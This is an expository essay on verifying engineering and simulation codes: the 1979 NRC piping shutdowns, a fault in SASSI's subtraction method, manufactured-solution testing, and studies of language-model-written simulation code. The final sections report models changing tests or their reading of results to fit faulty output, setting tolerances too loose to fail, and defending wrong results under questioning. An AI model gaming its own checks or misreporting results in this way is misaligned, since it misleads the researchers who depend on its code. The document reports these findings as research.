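For the reanalysis, NRC staff went beyond benchmarks. The owners first had to solve Brookhaven's benchmark problems with their replacement codes. Brookhaven then independently solved one real piping problem from each affected plant and compared its answers with the owners'. NRC staff also read parts of the Fortran listings to confirm directly that the programmed method was acceptable.

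Codes for structures other than piping had to meet lighter requirements. One way to justify such a code was to show that it was a recognised public program with enough "history of use". The example of ADLPIPE suggests that this is weak evidence that a code is correct. By Dingwell's account, it was the only publicly available program of its kind from 1968 to 1973, yet it added earthquake loads with their signs until a new option arrived in 1977.

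### Whether the shutdown was proportionate

The shutdown came during the oil crisis that followed the Iranian revolution. Devanney estimates that it raised American oil demand by 180,000 barrels a day and cost consumers at least $350 million. Its purpose was to guard against a pipe support failing in the largest earthquake on record. He thinks any sane comparison of costs and benefits would have favored keeping the plants running and strengthening the supports at the next planned outage.

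His figures look high. The NRC's estimates for the four reactors other than Surry 2 add up to about $1.3 million a day. Multiplying each reactor's estimate by the time until it could restart, between ten weeks and a little over five months, gives a total of roughly $160 million, not counting any rise in the oil price. The highest official estimate of the extra oil for those four reactors was about 92,000 barrels a day.

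His main complaint is fair, though. Kenneke (1979), in *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, told the commissioners a month after the orders that neither the NRC staff nor the plants' owners were weighing the risk of running the plants against the cost of shutting them down. He said this was partly because the effects of a severe earthquake were hard to predict. The NRC's lawyers also believed that the Commission had no authority to consider broad economic factors such as oil imports, but they thought it could let the plants run and schedule the repairs for later if it first found that this posed no undue risk.

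Witnesses for Stone & Webster had suggested milder measures to Congress, and the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, answered them in a letter to Representative John Dingell. He wrote that running at lower power would not help because the pipes would stay at the same temperature and pressure, and so under the same stress. An earthquake watch would be useless because nobody could forecast earthquakes, and extra staff would not change what operators did when one struck. His replies are sound, but they show only that these measures would not make the pipes safer. They do not show whether the danger was too great to tolerate for a few months.

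The NRC gave a better reason in its answers to Senator Hart. Reactor safety relies on backup systems, but one earthquake could both break the pipes that cool the reactor and disable the emergency cooling meant for that accident. The NRC estimated that the flaw raised the overall probability of a core melt to three to four times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study.

Denton had testified that the chance of shaking beyond the design level was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year at each site. Over five months, the chance would be at most about 1 in 2,400. But a pipe with too little support can fail in a smaller, more frequent earthquake. At Beaver Valley, about 95% of the calculated stresses and loads would have stayed within limits at the design level of 0.125 g, an eighth of the acceleration of gravity. The remaining 5% might have reached their limits at only 0.05 g, which the NRC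 expected once in hundreds of years rather than thousands. On 17 April, while Maine Yankee was shut, a magnitude 4.0 earthquake struck about ten kilometres away. It did no damage, and the NRC concluded that the shaking at the plant had been below the level at which a reactor must shut down for checks.

The reanalysis took more than 200 computer runs and led to fairly small repairs. Maine Yankee needed only five of those runs and had to stiffen the base plates of two supports, as the NRC recorded when it cleared the plant in May. Results up to the summer showed that Beaver Valley needed changes to six supports, three new snubbers and at least one reinforced branch connection. Stone & Webster's *Report on the Reanalysis of Safety-Related Piping Systems* (1979) included a plan for Beaver Valley's interim operation, under which the plant would shut down for inspection after any shaking above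 0.01 g. The NRC lifted the order for FitzPatrick on 14 August and allowed Surry 1 to run from 22 August.

These results support Devanney only in part, because the engineers changed more than the method of addition. For Beaver Valley and Surry, they also used a newer, less pessimistic model of how soil passes shaking to a building. Many supports at Beaver Valley passed only after the engineers left one type of load out of the calculation, which the current engineering code allowed. Kenneke noticed that owners preferred more detailed analysis to new hardware, apparently because a physical modification might require a public hearing and prolong the shutdown. The newer models may well have been more accurate. Still, the short list of repairs is better evidence of how much margin the engineers could find elsewhere than of how far signed addition had understated the loads.

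The NRC did not order any of the other 20 operating reactors on its October list to shut down. Most had used signed addition on a limited set of pipes, but the two Brunswick reactors had used it extensively and shut down voluntarily. On 13 March the NRC staff knew only that pipes at one plant exceeded their limits and that four other reactors had used the same code. An immediate shutdown was easier to defend for Beaver Valley, the plant with the overstressed pipes, than for Maine Yankee, where the staff had not found any.

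Parameter, Inc., a contractor, later reviewed the replies to the bulletin. Its *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-07* concluded that the NRC could close the matter for 111 of 124 facilities and proposed follow-up work for the other 13. It left the final check to a later NRC bulletin, *Seismic Analyses for As-Built Safety-Related Piping Systems* (1979), which dealt with the separate problem of inputs that do not match the plant. Even a code with the right method gives the wrong stress if an input, such as the weight of Beaver Valley's valves, is wrong.

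## The earthquake code whose recommended method failed at some frequencies

The piping codes behind the 1979 shutdowns took the shaking of the building as an input. Engineers at American nuclear sites mostly calculate that shaking with SASSI, the System for Analysis of Soil-Structure Interaction, which John Lysmer and his doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in 1981. In 2010, engineers at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that the method recommended in the SASSI manual gave wrong results at some frequencies. By then, the US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the laboratory, had relied on that method for about ten years.

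### Subtracting the soil that the builders dug out

A reactor building is heavy enough to push back on the soil, so it does not simply follow the ground. SASSI calculates the combined motion of soil and building one frequency at a time, finding how far a chosen point in the building moves when the open ground nearby moves by one unit. Engineers call the curve of this ratio against frequency a transfer function. They combine it with the design earthquake to get the motion of a floor, then use that motion to calculate the response spectrum that the floor's pumps, pipes and electrical cabinets have to withstand.

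It is fairly easy to calculate how flat, layered ground shakes, but much harder if the ground has a hole in it for a basement. Lysmer's group avoided the hole. Their code leaves the ground whole, adds the building, and takes away the block of soil that the builders dug out:

resistance of the whole = undisturbed ground + building − excavated soil

Each term describes how strongly that part resists motion at the given frequency. The answer is correct only if the excavated block moves exactly as the same soil moves in the undisturbed ground, so that the two cancel. SASSI's original method, the direct method, enforces this at every node, or grid point, on the faces of the block and inside it. This takes a lot of computation because, for each frequency, the code must invert a matrix that links all of these nodes to each other.

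In 1998 C. C. Chin, a doctoral student at Berkeley, described the subtraction method, which matches the two motions only at the nodes on the sides and bottom of the block. Despite the name, both methods subtract the soil. In *Comparison of SASSI Subtraction, Extended Subtraction and Direct Methods* (2013), Carey, Amin and colleagues tried the subtraction method on a model of a building at DOE's Savannah River Site, whose basement is about 46 metres square and 15 metres deep. The method matched 556 nodes instead of 1,536 and cut the run time by about 90%. Farhang Ostadan, one of SASSI's developers, had recommended it in the 2009 user manual as a primary method "without loss of any accuracy".

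### Where the two methods part

In the summer of 2010, G. Mertz and three colleagues compared the two methods for Los Alamos. The subtraction method produced responses that the Department of Energy (2013), in a later project plan, called "physically unrealizable". DOE then set up problems of its own. In July 2011 the Department of Energy (2011) reported that the methods generally diverge when three conditions coincide:

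- part of the structure is below ground;
- its foundation is wide and shallow;
- it responds at frequencies close to or above the first natural frequency of the excavated soil.

The natural frequency matters because the subtraction method leaves the top and inside of the block free to move. The block can then vibrate in ways that the same soil cannot when it is part of the ground.

In one of DOE's test problems, the block is 15.2 metres square and 7.32 metres deep, and shear waves, which shake the soil sideways, travel through it at 244 metres a second. A very wide layer of this soil, held only at the bottom, would sway at 244/(4 × 7.32), or about 8.3 Hz. Holding the sides as well raises the frequency to 16.9 Hz. The transfer functions from the two methods start to differ at about 15 Hz, with a major deviation at 16.6 Hz. In another problem, with stiffer soil and a block of the same depth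 but twice as wide, holding the sides raised the frequency by only a third, whereas in the first problem it doubled. The sides of a wide block do little to restrain its middle, which is probably why wide, shallow foundations cause trouble.

Mansour Tabatabaie, a co-author of the original code, had studied a similar shortcut, the skin model, in his 1982 dissertation. In *Accuracy of the Subtraction Model Used in SASSI* (2013), he explains that the code calculates the undisturbed ground and the excavated block by different numerical methods, so terms that should cancel do not quite do so. This could matter most near a natural frequency, as a calculation with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose both terms behave like 1/(f₀ − f), where f is the shaking frequency and f₀ is the block's natural frequency, and that one method gives f₀ as 16.9 Hz and the other as 17.1 Hz. The two terms then differ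 by 0.0014 at 5 Hz and by 0.83 at 16.5 Hz, 600 times as much.

Tabatabaie doubts that the block's natural frequencies are the whole explanation. When he also matched the motions at the ground surface, the false peaks disappeared, even though the block still had natural frequencies within the range he studied. He suspects that artificial waves at the unmatched surface help trap energy in the block.

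To find out which method was wrong, engineers could compare both with a third answer. S. M. Day had published a solution for a rigid cylinder buried in uniform soil in 1977, four years before SASSI existed. Both Tabatabaie and Carey and colleagues found that the direct method matched Day's solution closely, while the subtraction method matched it only up to about a₀ = 3, where

a₀ = 2πfR/V

and R is the radius of the foundation and V the speed of shear waves in the soil. The wavelength of the shaking is V/f, so at a₀ = 3 it is about 2.1R, or roughly the width of the foundation. The method therefore works for waves longer than the foundation is wide. For the Savannah River basement, the limit comes at about 7 Hz.

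The limit is only a rule of thumb. Tabatabaie also modelled a concrete building, 30 by 55 metres, on uniform soil. For a circular foundation of the same area, a₀ = 3 corresponds to about 5 Hz, but the transfer functions did not begin to differ until about 15 Hz.

### Why the results passed review

An analyst who wanted to check a result from the subtraction method had few independent results to compare it with. Nearly all SASSI calculations for structures with basements at DOE sites in the previous ten years had used that method. Another company's version of the code would probably not have helped, because the fault appeared to be in every version descended from SASSI2000, the edition Berkeley released around 2000. Only the direct method was likely to expose the fault, and engineers had adopted the subtraction method because it took less computation than the direct one.

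The standard grid check also did not reveal the problem. According to SASSI's manuals, soil elements of size h carry waves reliably up to a frequency of V/(5h). For the 15-metre block, that limit is 26.7 Hz, well above the 15 Hz at which the results went wrong. In a test problem with stiff soil, the grid was adequate up to 50 Hz and the direct method worked well over that whole range, but the subtraction method became unstable at about 27 Hz. Engineers expect accuracy to decline gradually above the grid's limit, so they had no reason to look for a sudden failure below it.

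The fault was harder to see in the final results than in the intermediate ones. For the 15-metre block, the transfer functions clearly differed, but the Department of Energy found acceptable agreement between the response spectra. Carey and colleagues found the same with their three cylinders. A floor's spectrum depends on both the transfer function and the earthquake. If the earthquake has little energy at a given frequency, a large error in the transfer function there barely changes the spectrum, which remains a smooth curve of the usual shape.

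The transfer functions looked odd, with sharp peaks and valleys where the direct method gave a smooth line. But real buildings also produce peaks, so a reviewer has to know which ones to expect. DOE recommended that an analyst with at least five years' experience of SASSI re-examine earlier work and look for peaks and valleys that neither the structure nor the soil could explain. This is still a plausibility check, though a better one than looking at the spectra. Repeating the calculation with more matched nodes depends less on the reviewer's judgment, because a sound result should hardly change.

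### How much the error mattered

Whether the false peaks affected the final design depended on the earthquake. DOE ran one of its models, which had a basement 6 metres deep, with two kinds of motion. The motion for a site in the western United States was strongest at about 1.5 Hz, and the fault barely affected the spectra. The motion for an eastern site was strongest at about 25 Hz, and the differences in the spectra were large enough that they might influence the choice of equipment. A company that checked its results only at a western site could have correctly concluded that the method worked there, then wrongly relied on it at an eastern site.

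The error could also be an overestimate or an underestimate, as the Department of Energy warned users in *OE-3* (2011), an August notice about operating experience. In many cases the transfer function dipped at a frequency just below the troublesome one and then rose to a false peak. Equipment that responds at the frequency of the dip would face more shaking than its designers had allowed for. In Tabatabaie's concrete building, the subtraction method gave peak accelerations between 88 and 127% of the direct method's on soil, and between 87 and 135% on hard rock. A generous safety margin might cover a 13% underestimate, but he examined only selected points in a single simplified building.

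DOE built another test problem to show that the fault could affect results that designers use. It placed a basement of the same size in softer soil and attached small masses on springs to the base to represent equipment. The two methods' results diverged near 12 Hz, and masses with natural frequencies close to that responded very differently under the two methods.

### The Board's letter and the missing history

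The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, oversees safety at DOE's nuclear weapons sites. Its staff described their concerns in *Issues Related to the SASSI Computer Software* (2011), and its chairman, Peter Winokur, wrote to DOE on 8 April 2011. The Board had surveyed four projects and found that they varied widely in how they assured the quality of SASSI. It also objected that no consistent set of test problems showed that the code did only what it was supposed to do, and did all of it, for the kinds of building DOE was designing.

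The Department of Energy's (DOE) own inquiry had already found that nobody could fully trace how people had verified and validated SASSI over the years. Berkeley had released source code, engineering firms had modified it, and many versions were in use. DOE reviewers found that most of the four projects' answers to the Board had too little detail to show whether the projects had followed the rules, although nothing in them readily showed a violation.

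The Board had criticised quality assurance for safety software at DOE's defence sites in a technical report of January 2000, and it made a formal recommendation on the subject in 2002. DOE's *Latest News* page lists a letter about the department's plan to carry out that recommendation as late as February 2008, two years before the Los Alamos finding. By then, a federal regulation, 10 CFR Part 830, required quality assurance at DOE's nuclear facilities, and a departmental order listed ten activities for safety software, including testing and control over changes.

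Better compliance alone would probably not have exposed the fault. In a 2011 questionnaire, DOE asked contractors how they compared SASSI with hand calculations, comparable proven programs or measurements. A contractor could have answered well by citing agreement with another company's SASSI, which probably had the same fault, or with a hand calculation for low-frequency shaking, where the method is accurate. Contractors also needed a test at the frequencies where the method fails. DOE said the test problems then available were of limited use for sites with complicated soil and for buildings as large as its own.

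### The source code that others owned

The Board wanted the Department of Energy (DOE) to address the need for a root-cause analysis, an investigation of where and why the subtraction method goes wrong. DOE replied in July 2011 that the code's owners would probably have to inspect its source, and that several factors, including funding, made this impractical. DOE did not own any version of SASSI, and no single organisation owned them all. DOE was still confident that it knew the conditions under which the method was unreliable, and it enclosed 11 test problems as evidence. These ranged from the simple concrete block to models of real facilities, including the plutonium building at Los Alamos.

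Tests of this kind can show where a code fails without explaining why. DOE's engineers could tell users to distrust results above the natural frequency of the excavated soil, but they found no clear relation between the size of the error and the details of the grid, so they told users to assess the effect case by case.

Private ownership of the code seems to have been less of an obstacle to explaining this fault than DOE feared. By 2015 DOE's peer reviewers had explained the false peaks as resonances of the soil inside the excavated block. That explanation concerns the method, which was public, and every company that used the method had the same problem. Private source code is harder to work around when a company has changed the program, because verification covers only one fixed version. DOE therefore asked design firms that had modified SASSI to develop test problems for their own versions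 and run them on the same computer platform they used for design work.

### A defence of the method within limits

Carey, two other Savannah River engineers and Ostadan did not dispute the fault. They argued in 2013 that the subtraction method is an approximation, that users give up some accuracy for a shorter run time whenever they choose an approximation, and that the method is sound up to a₀ = 3. SASSI's 2010 manual gave the same limit. For their Savannah River building, the method gave a conservative spectrum, but they warned against assuming it would do so elsewhere.

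They also showed that users could raise the limit by matching one more layer of nodes halfway down the block. This extended version agreed with the direct method up to a₀ = 8 for the Savannah River building and took about 60% less time. The modified method that DOE examined adds the nodes at the ground surface instead, and in Tabatabaie's building its peak accelerations were within 1% of the direct method's. Ghiocel Predictive Technologies' *Technical Note GPT-001-430-2012* (2012) treats both the original and the modified method as "short cuts" meant to stay accurate over a range that matters in practice.

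This is a reasonable defence of how engineers can use the method now. Every numerical method has a range, and a user who knows that this one's ends at 7 Hz can decide whether that is enough. The defence does not excuse the earlier calculations, because the manual said the method lost no accuracy and analysts had no reason to check. That claim is harder to understand because Tabatabaie had found in 1982 that the skin model was acceptable only at very low frequencies, and its developers did not recommend it for practical use. The Department of Energy noted that the modified method, which adds nodes, can also become unstable, at higher frequencies, and that an arbitrary choice of extra nodes does not always bring the answer closer to the direct method's.

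### The test problems of 2011 to 2015

DOE had promised further test problems by July 2012 if money allowed. In autumn 2011, two large projects, a plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos and a uranium plant at Y-12 in Tennessee, were still in design. Thompson (2011), in *Additional analysis to support resolution of concerns with the System for Analysis*, told the managers of both sites that concerns remained and that SASSI needed more test problems representing the ground conditions at their sites.

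The team planned to test the program's modules separately first, and to test the whole system only after the modules had reproduced basic results. One module test would apply a load at the boundary between two soil layers and check the movement the code calculated around it. A consulting firm, Carl J. Costantino & Associates, did the work on one version, SDE-SASSI 2.0. Three outside specialists reviewed the work as it progressed. Mertz and two of his Los Alamos co-authors later wrote a paper on the fault for the same firm, so the people who had found it were close to the testing.

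DOE finished in August 2015, three years later than it had first hoped, and published 12 sets of calculations for all users. It told the Board that it had addressed every concern in the 2011 letter (Department of Energy, 2015). The calculations did not test the subtraction method, and DOE cautioned users against it.

The reviewers preferred the direct method, then the modified or extended methods if a problem was too large for it. They still allowed the plain subtraction method as a last choice. Anyone who uses a method other than the direct one must first compare the two on essentially the same problem, over the range of soil and building properties that matters, and submit the comparison to peer review. The comparison can use a simpler model with the same essential features, so the user does not have to run the full direct calculation.

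## Testing a code against an answer chosen in advance

S. M. Day's formula for a buried cylinder gave engineers an independent answer to compare SASSI with. Where no such formula exists, testers can use the method of manufactured solutions, which starts from a chosen answer and works back to a problem that it solves. Roache and Steinberg published the first systematic account in 1984. Roache (2019) recalls in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* that even senior researchers misunderstood the idea at first. Many specialists now regard it as the "gold standard" for verifying codes that solve differential equations.

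### Working backwards from the answer

Steady heat conduction along a bar gives about the simplest equation on which to try this:

−u″ = f

Suppose a code solves −u″ = f for the steady temperature u(x) along a bar from x = 0 to x = 1, with both ends held at zero. Here f is the heat supplied at each point, and the units make the conductivity equal to 1. An engineer would normally know f and want u, but the tester starts by choosing u = sin(πx). Differentiating twice gives u″ = −π² sin(πx), so the source that produces this temperature is f = π² sin(πx). The tester enters that source and the end temperatures, runs the code and measures how far the result is from the sine curve.

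The code receives only f and the end temperatures and has to find u as it would in any other calculation, so the test isn't circular, although Roache concedes that it sounds that way. The tester has the easier job of differentiating a formula, which is mechanical, unlike solving many equations.

The method therefore works for equations that nobody can solve by hand. One of Roache's examples is the Burgers equation, a one-dimensional stand-in for fluid flow:

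∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − α ∂²u/∂x² = 0

He chooses U = A + sin(x − Ct), a wave that travels at constant speed C. This does not satisfy the equation. Substituting it into the left side leaves a remainder,

Q = −C cos B + (A + sin B) cos B + α sin B, where B = x − Ct

and if Q replaces the zero on the right, the wave becomes an exact solution. For larger systems of equations, algebra software derives the remainder and writes it out as program text.

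The chosen answer need not be physically possible, since the code solves the same equations either way. Roache thinks realistic answers often make worse tests, because some of their terms are too small to reveal a mistake. The *MMS Procedure Overview*, a guide from the US energy laboratory NETL, recommends smooth formulas whose terms are of similar size. It also advises against values that trigger physical limits inside the code, such as a rule that stops a concentration from becoming negative.

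A single run does not settle much, because even a correct code has some error on any finite grid. The tester therefore repeats the run on finer grids and calculates the observed order of accuracy,

p = log(e₁/e₂) / log(h₁/h₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors at grid spacings h₁ and h₂. The documentation gives the order that the method should achieve. For central differences, as in the fuel-rod example, it is 2.

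### A fault that improves the answer

The table shows the largest error along the bar for two versions of a central-difference code, one correct and one with the conductivity set 1% too high.

| Grid spacing h | Error, correct code | Error, faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.0017 |
| 0.05 | 0.0021 | 0.0079 |
| 0.025 | 0.0005 | 0.0094 |

The correct code's error falls by a factor of four with each grid refinement, so the observed order p is about 2. But on the coarsest grid, the faulty code is about five times as accurate as the correct one. The coarse grid makes the temperatures 0.83% too high and the extra conductivity makes them about 1% too low, so the two errors nearly cancel. With nine intervals instead of ten, the faulty code would be off by only 0.0002. As the grid gets finer, the faulty code's grid error disappears and the conductivity error remains, so the total error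 approaches 0.0099. Its observed order is −2.2 for the first pair of grids and −0.3 for the second.

A plausibility check would miss this fault because nobody can see a 1% error in a smooth curve. Solution verification would miss it too. Without the exact answer, an analyst can only compare the faulty code's results with each other. The peaks are 0.9983, 0.9921 and 0.9906. The second difference is about a quarter of the first, which indicates second-order convergence, but the results are converging to the wrong temperature.

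Errors that cancel like this can also make a model appear validated. Roache points out that other developers who program the same model correctly will then get different results and not know why. He says this has happened in fluid dynamics, where codes that supposedly contain the same turbulence model have disagreed because of coding mistakes and incomplete documentation.

### Faults planted on purpose

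Kambiz Salari and Patrick Knupp of Sandia National Laboratories claim in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. In 2000, they tried it on a full fluid-flow code that Salari had written and verified, with options for compressible and incompressible flow. Knupp put mistakes into the code, and Salari tested it without knowing what Knupp had done.

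Roache describes 21 cases. One was a placebo in which Knupp had changed nothing, which guards against a tester who finds a fault everywhere. Several others involved something besides the solution itself, such as a wrong time step or an error in processing the output. Salari caught all ten mistakes that would affect accuracy and several less serious ones. He missed several that Roache calls formal mistakes, which do not change the order of convergence. For example, a mistake in an iterative solver may make it take longer to reach the same answer. Roache does not count this as a verification failure, because the result is no less accurate.

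This is stronger evidence than most checks have, because someone knew exactly what was wrong with each version. Researchers can test any other check in the same way, including an automated grader. Ten faults is still a small sample, since a method that misses a quarter of such faults would catch all ten about once in 18 tries. The perfect score is also partly due to how Roache sorts the mistakes, because a mistake that affects accuracy as the grid is refined is almost by definition one an order test can detect.

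In *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2001), Shawn Pautz applied the method to Attila, a Los Alamos code that calculates how radiation travels through matter. Some of his chosen solutions were constant or varied linearly in space. Attila's numerical method should reproduce these exactly, so any error beyond rounding meant a fault. These simple tests exposed faults that nobody had planted: mistakes in the input routines, a division by zero when two scattering coefficients were equal, and mishandled boundary data in infrared calculations.

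Pautz's tests on finer grids revealed a different kind of error, in the developers' expectations rather than in the program. He found that averages over the whole problem converged at third order, while values in individual cells converged at second order. Attila's developers had believed that every quantity converged at third order because the earlier analysis had covered only one spatial dimension. A mismatch between observed and documented order therefore needs investigation before anyone changes the code. The developers of Nalu, a fluid-flow code, likewise report that verification often reveals algorithm problems that would otherwise stay unknown.

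Roache argues that once a code has passed a test with a complicated solution that exercises every term, further tests on simple problems are nearly pointless as verification. Pautz's experience gives two practical reasons to keep the simple problems. Refining space, angle and energy together made the calculations too large, and smaller problems made it easier to find the faulty part of the program.

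### What the order of accuracy does not reveal

A passing result covers only the parts of the program that the test has used. Suppose the bar's conductivity k varies from place to place. The equation is then −(k u′)′ = f, which expands to

−k u″ − k′ u′ = f

and suppose the programmer forgot the second term. If the tester uses a constant k, then k′ is zero, the missing term makes no difference, and the code passes with an order of 2. If the tester chooses k = 1 + x and keeps u = sin(πx), the error settles at about 0.065 however fine the grid.

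Tests of real codes have been as weak as the one with constant k. Roache criticises early accuracy claims for commercial fluid-flow codes because they rested on simple flows in which the advection terms, which describe how a moving fluid carries its own momentum, play no part. A manufactured solution can also leave terms untested. If it is the sum of a function of x and a function of y, any term that contains a mixed derivative in x and y vanishes, however complicated the two functions are.

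Each combination of options that affect one another needs its own study on several grids, so a code with 100 such combinations needs 100 studies. In a presentation on its verification methods, Sandia National Laboratories (2013) included a tool for tracking which features the tests cover. Pautz had not tested Attila's treatment of electrons, or of particles that gain energy when they scatter. NETL's advice to stay clear of physical limits built into the code is sensible for measuring the order, but it leaves the code that enforces those limits untested.

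Some faults leave the order unchanged even in code that the test runs. Suppose the programmer replaces the heat source at each grid point with the average of its values at the two neighbouring points. The errors at h = 0.1 and 0.05 are then 0.041 and 0.010, five times those of the correct code, but the observed order is still 2. The answer converges to the right one, so the fault does no harm on a very fine grid, but on an ordinary grid the result is much less accurate than the documentation implies.

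A tester can catch this by checking the size of the error as well as its order. For this problem, theory predicts an error of about π²h²/12, or 0.0082 at h = 0.1, but the faulty code's error is 0.041, about five times too large. *Rigorous Code Verification* (Mousseau, Krueger and Hassan, 2019) proposes another tool to use with manufactured solutions.

Discontinuities such as shock waves cause a different problem. Pressure jumps at a shock, so the tester cannot derive a source by differentiating across it, and a method that is second-order elsewhere may drop to first order there. One remedy is to test the treatment of shocks separately, on simple flows with exact solutions. This assumes that the rest of the code does not interfere with that treatment, and the tester needs to know the code's structure to justify the assumption. Roache also describes how, in 2015, Woods and Starkey divided the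 region of integration at the jump so that they could test the whole code in one step.

Singular equations, which contain a term that grows without limit at some point, are hard to test because the tester may have to calculate the source term numerically. Errors in that calculation can then hide errors in the code. Cox (2018), in *Solid Mechanics Code Verification*, describes a similar difficulty with Sierra/SM, a structural code at Sandia. Comparisons with inexact reference solutions often converged poorly, and Cox warns against blaming the code for a defect in the test.

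Errors in the test itself can also make a correct code fail. Pautz first entered the source as values at single points, which changed the order of accuracy he observed until he weighted them as Attila's method requires. In another study that Roache reports, the first attempt at verification failed because algebra software had written the source's constants in only single precision. Stopping an iterative solver too early will also spoil the test. Rider, a reviewer, objected that deriving the sources is difficult, error-prone and a large burden on developers. Roache agrees that this is a burden but thinks traditional tests are more error-prone. He estimates that one manufactured solution could replace ten simplified problems, so testing 100 combinations of options would take 100 grid studies instead of 1,000.

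The tester derives the source term from the documented equations, so the test cannot detect a wrong method that the documents prescribe. Signed addition in PIPESTRESS seems to have been such a method.

### Why reactor cooling codes are harder to test

Attila suits the method well because it already accepted sources that vary in space, energy and angle. Pautz could even test its calculation of whether a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by adding a source to an equation that normally has none. The method is much harder to apply to RELAP5-3D, a code that calculates how water and steam move through a reactor's whole cooling system. RELAP5-3D uses formulas fitted to experiments for friction and heat transfer, and it switches formulas as the flow changes from bubbles to larger pockets of steam or a mist of droplets. A smooth manufactured solution that stays within one flow pattern leaves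 the others untested, while one that crosses a change of formula can lose the expected order of accuracy.

Another problem is that the simplest equations for water and steam sharing one pressure are ill-posed. Small ripples grow faster as the grid gets finer, so the results do not approach a limit and the order of accuracy has no meaning. Extra terms can suppress the ripples, but a tester then has to include them in the documented equations. A coarse grid can also suppress them, but only if the tester gives up refining it. The method fits individual parts of such a code, like heat conduction in the fuel, much better than the flow of water and steam as a whole.

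Developers of cooling codes therefore depend more on simple problems with known answers, on experiments, and on comparing each new version with the last. Comparing versions catches accidental changes but misses faults present from the start. Some developers of other codes avoid this weakness by rerunning tests with known answers whenever the program changes. Sandia's presentation recommends this use of verification tests, and PyLith's *Method of Manufactured Solutions* describes similar tests for a code that models the deformation of the Earth's crust.

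The NRC sponsored *Rigorous Code Verification*. But Roache cites a 2015 reassessment by Roy, who concluded that users generally cannot assume that commercial, open-source or government codes have been verified, although the main techniques had existed for decades.

### Simulation code written by language models

Language models can now write simulation code from a plain-English description, and researchers have often judged the result by whether it runs. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) introduces MooseBench, a set of 220 audited cases from seven areas of physics, and shows that generated code can run even when it encodes the wrong equations. The cases use MOOSE, a simulation framework whose input has an explicit mathematical meaning. A program can therefore compare the equations in the input with those the user intended, without running the simulation or relying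 on the language model's judgment. This checks whether the code has the right equations, which an order test does not.

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) cites earlier systems that automated two simulation frameworks with success rates of 80 to 93%. Most of the problems involved only one kind of physics, and mistakes tended to show up as malformed input or a solver that failed to converge. Wrong results were harder to spot when several kinds of physics were involved. In some cases the model produced sophisticated and consistent arguments for a wrong result, and further questions led to more justification instead of a correction. Newcomers are badly placed to resist this because they are still learning the physics they need to recognise the error.

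A person who knows the physics can sometimes catch errors that automated checks miss. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026), researchers asked language models to write scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. One script by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every automated stage, but a human checker rejected it on physical grounds. The automated stages were good at catching structural mistakes but poor at catching inconsistent assumptions.

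### A program that checks the mathematics

The largest claimed improvement comes from Yang's March 2026 preprint, *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*. It describes a system in which one agent turns a request into a written specification, another writes and runs the solver, and a third, the Judge, checks their work. Before any code runs, the Judge checks whether the units match, whether the problem has a unique and stable solution, and whether the numerical method should converge. Afterwards it checks conservation laws, symmetries, physical bounds and how closely the result satisfies the equations.

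Yang counts a wrong answer returned without a warning as a silent failure. Without the Judge, this happened in 56 of 134 cases (42%). Mathematical checks before the run reduced the number to eight (6%). Checks after the run, many of which are in effect plausibility checks, caught six of those eight, leaving two (1.5%). Both remaining failures occurred where a small change in conditions switches the simulated system from one behaviour to another, as when a loaded column buckles to one side.

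Of the 134 cases, 12 are problems that Yang used to design the checks, and 50 are inputs meant to make the system fail. The other 72 are the most informative, because 12 outside scientists submitted them from their own research and an independent coordinator collected them before the system ran any. On these, the Judge raised the success rate from 53% to 89%. Of the eight tasks that did not succeed, the Judge refused five, two ran out of memory, and one produced a wrong answer. The refusals are better than wrong answers because they don't mislead the user.

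Yang, the only author, works for the company that develops the system and acknowledges this as a significant conflict of interest. Three outside researchers repeated the results, but only for the 12 problems that informed the design. The reported error bounds also assume that the specification describes the right problem, and a language model writes the specification. In 20 of the adversarial cases, the model wrote the wrong equations four times. Yang says in one place that the Judge caught all four and in another that it catches 75%. Yang treats the 1.5% as a lower bound on the failure rate near such switches in behaviour.

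The checks before the run also differ from an order test. They assess the method the agent has chosen, but a sound method can still be programmed incorrectly. For example, setting a conductivity 1% too high would not change the units, the stability or the expected order of the method.

### When the author of the code also writes the tests

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) measured how well models write simulation code and how well they test it. The 17 tasks extend *FEM-Bench* (2025), a set of introductory tasks, and use the finite element method, which divides a structure into small pieces and solves for the forces and movements in each. Each of 15 models wrote every program five times without being able to run it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% correct, and the weakest model got 32.9% correct. On the hardest task, four of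 75 attempts succeeded.

Writing the code and testing it proved to be rather different skills. In a separate trial, the models wrote tests that had to accept a correct program and reject known faulty ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 82.6%, while Claude Fable 5.1, the best at writing programs, scored 49.9%.

Hamdi and colleagues then let six models run, test and revise their programs before submitting them. Of the 926 programs that the models submitted, 249, or 27%, were still wrong. The researchers studied how the models had checked these 249:

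- In 73% of the failures, the tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs.
- In 70%, the model had relied on general properties, such as symmetry, as proof that the numbers were right.
- In 28.5%, the program and the tests contained the same error or unchecked assumption.
- In 12%, the model changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program's output.

The categories overlap and cover only failures, so they do not show how often a model that relies on symmetry gets the program wrong. Language models also sorted the failures into the categories. Three agreed completely on 104 cases, and a fourth decided the other 145.

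The individual cases resemble the human ones. One model, GLM-5.2, treated its program as confirmed because a matrix was symmetric and the program responded correctly to rigid motion, but the program then failed on a distorted grid. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results, so its tests passed. In a third case, a model set a tolerance so wide that the test would have passed even if the structure had not moved.

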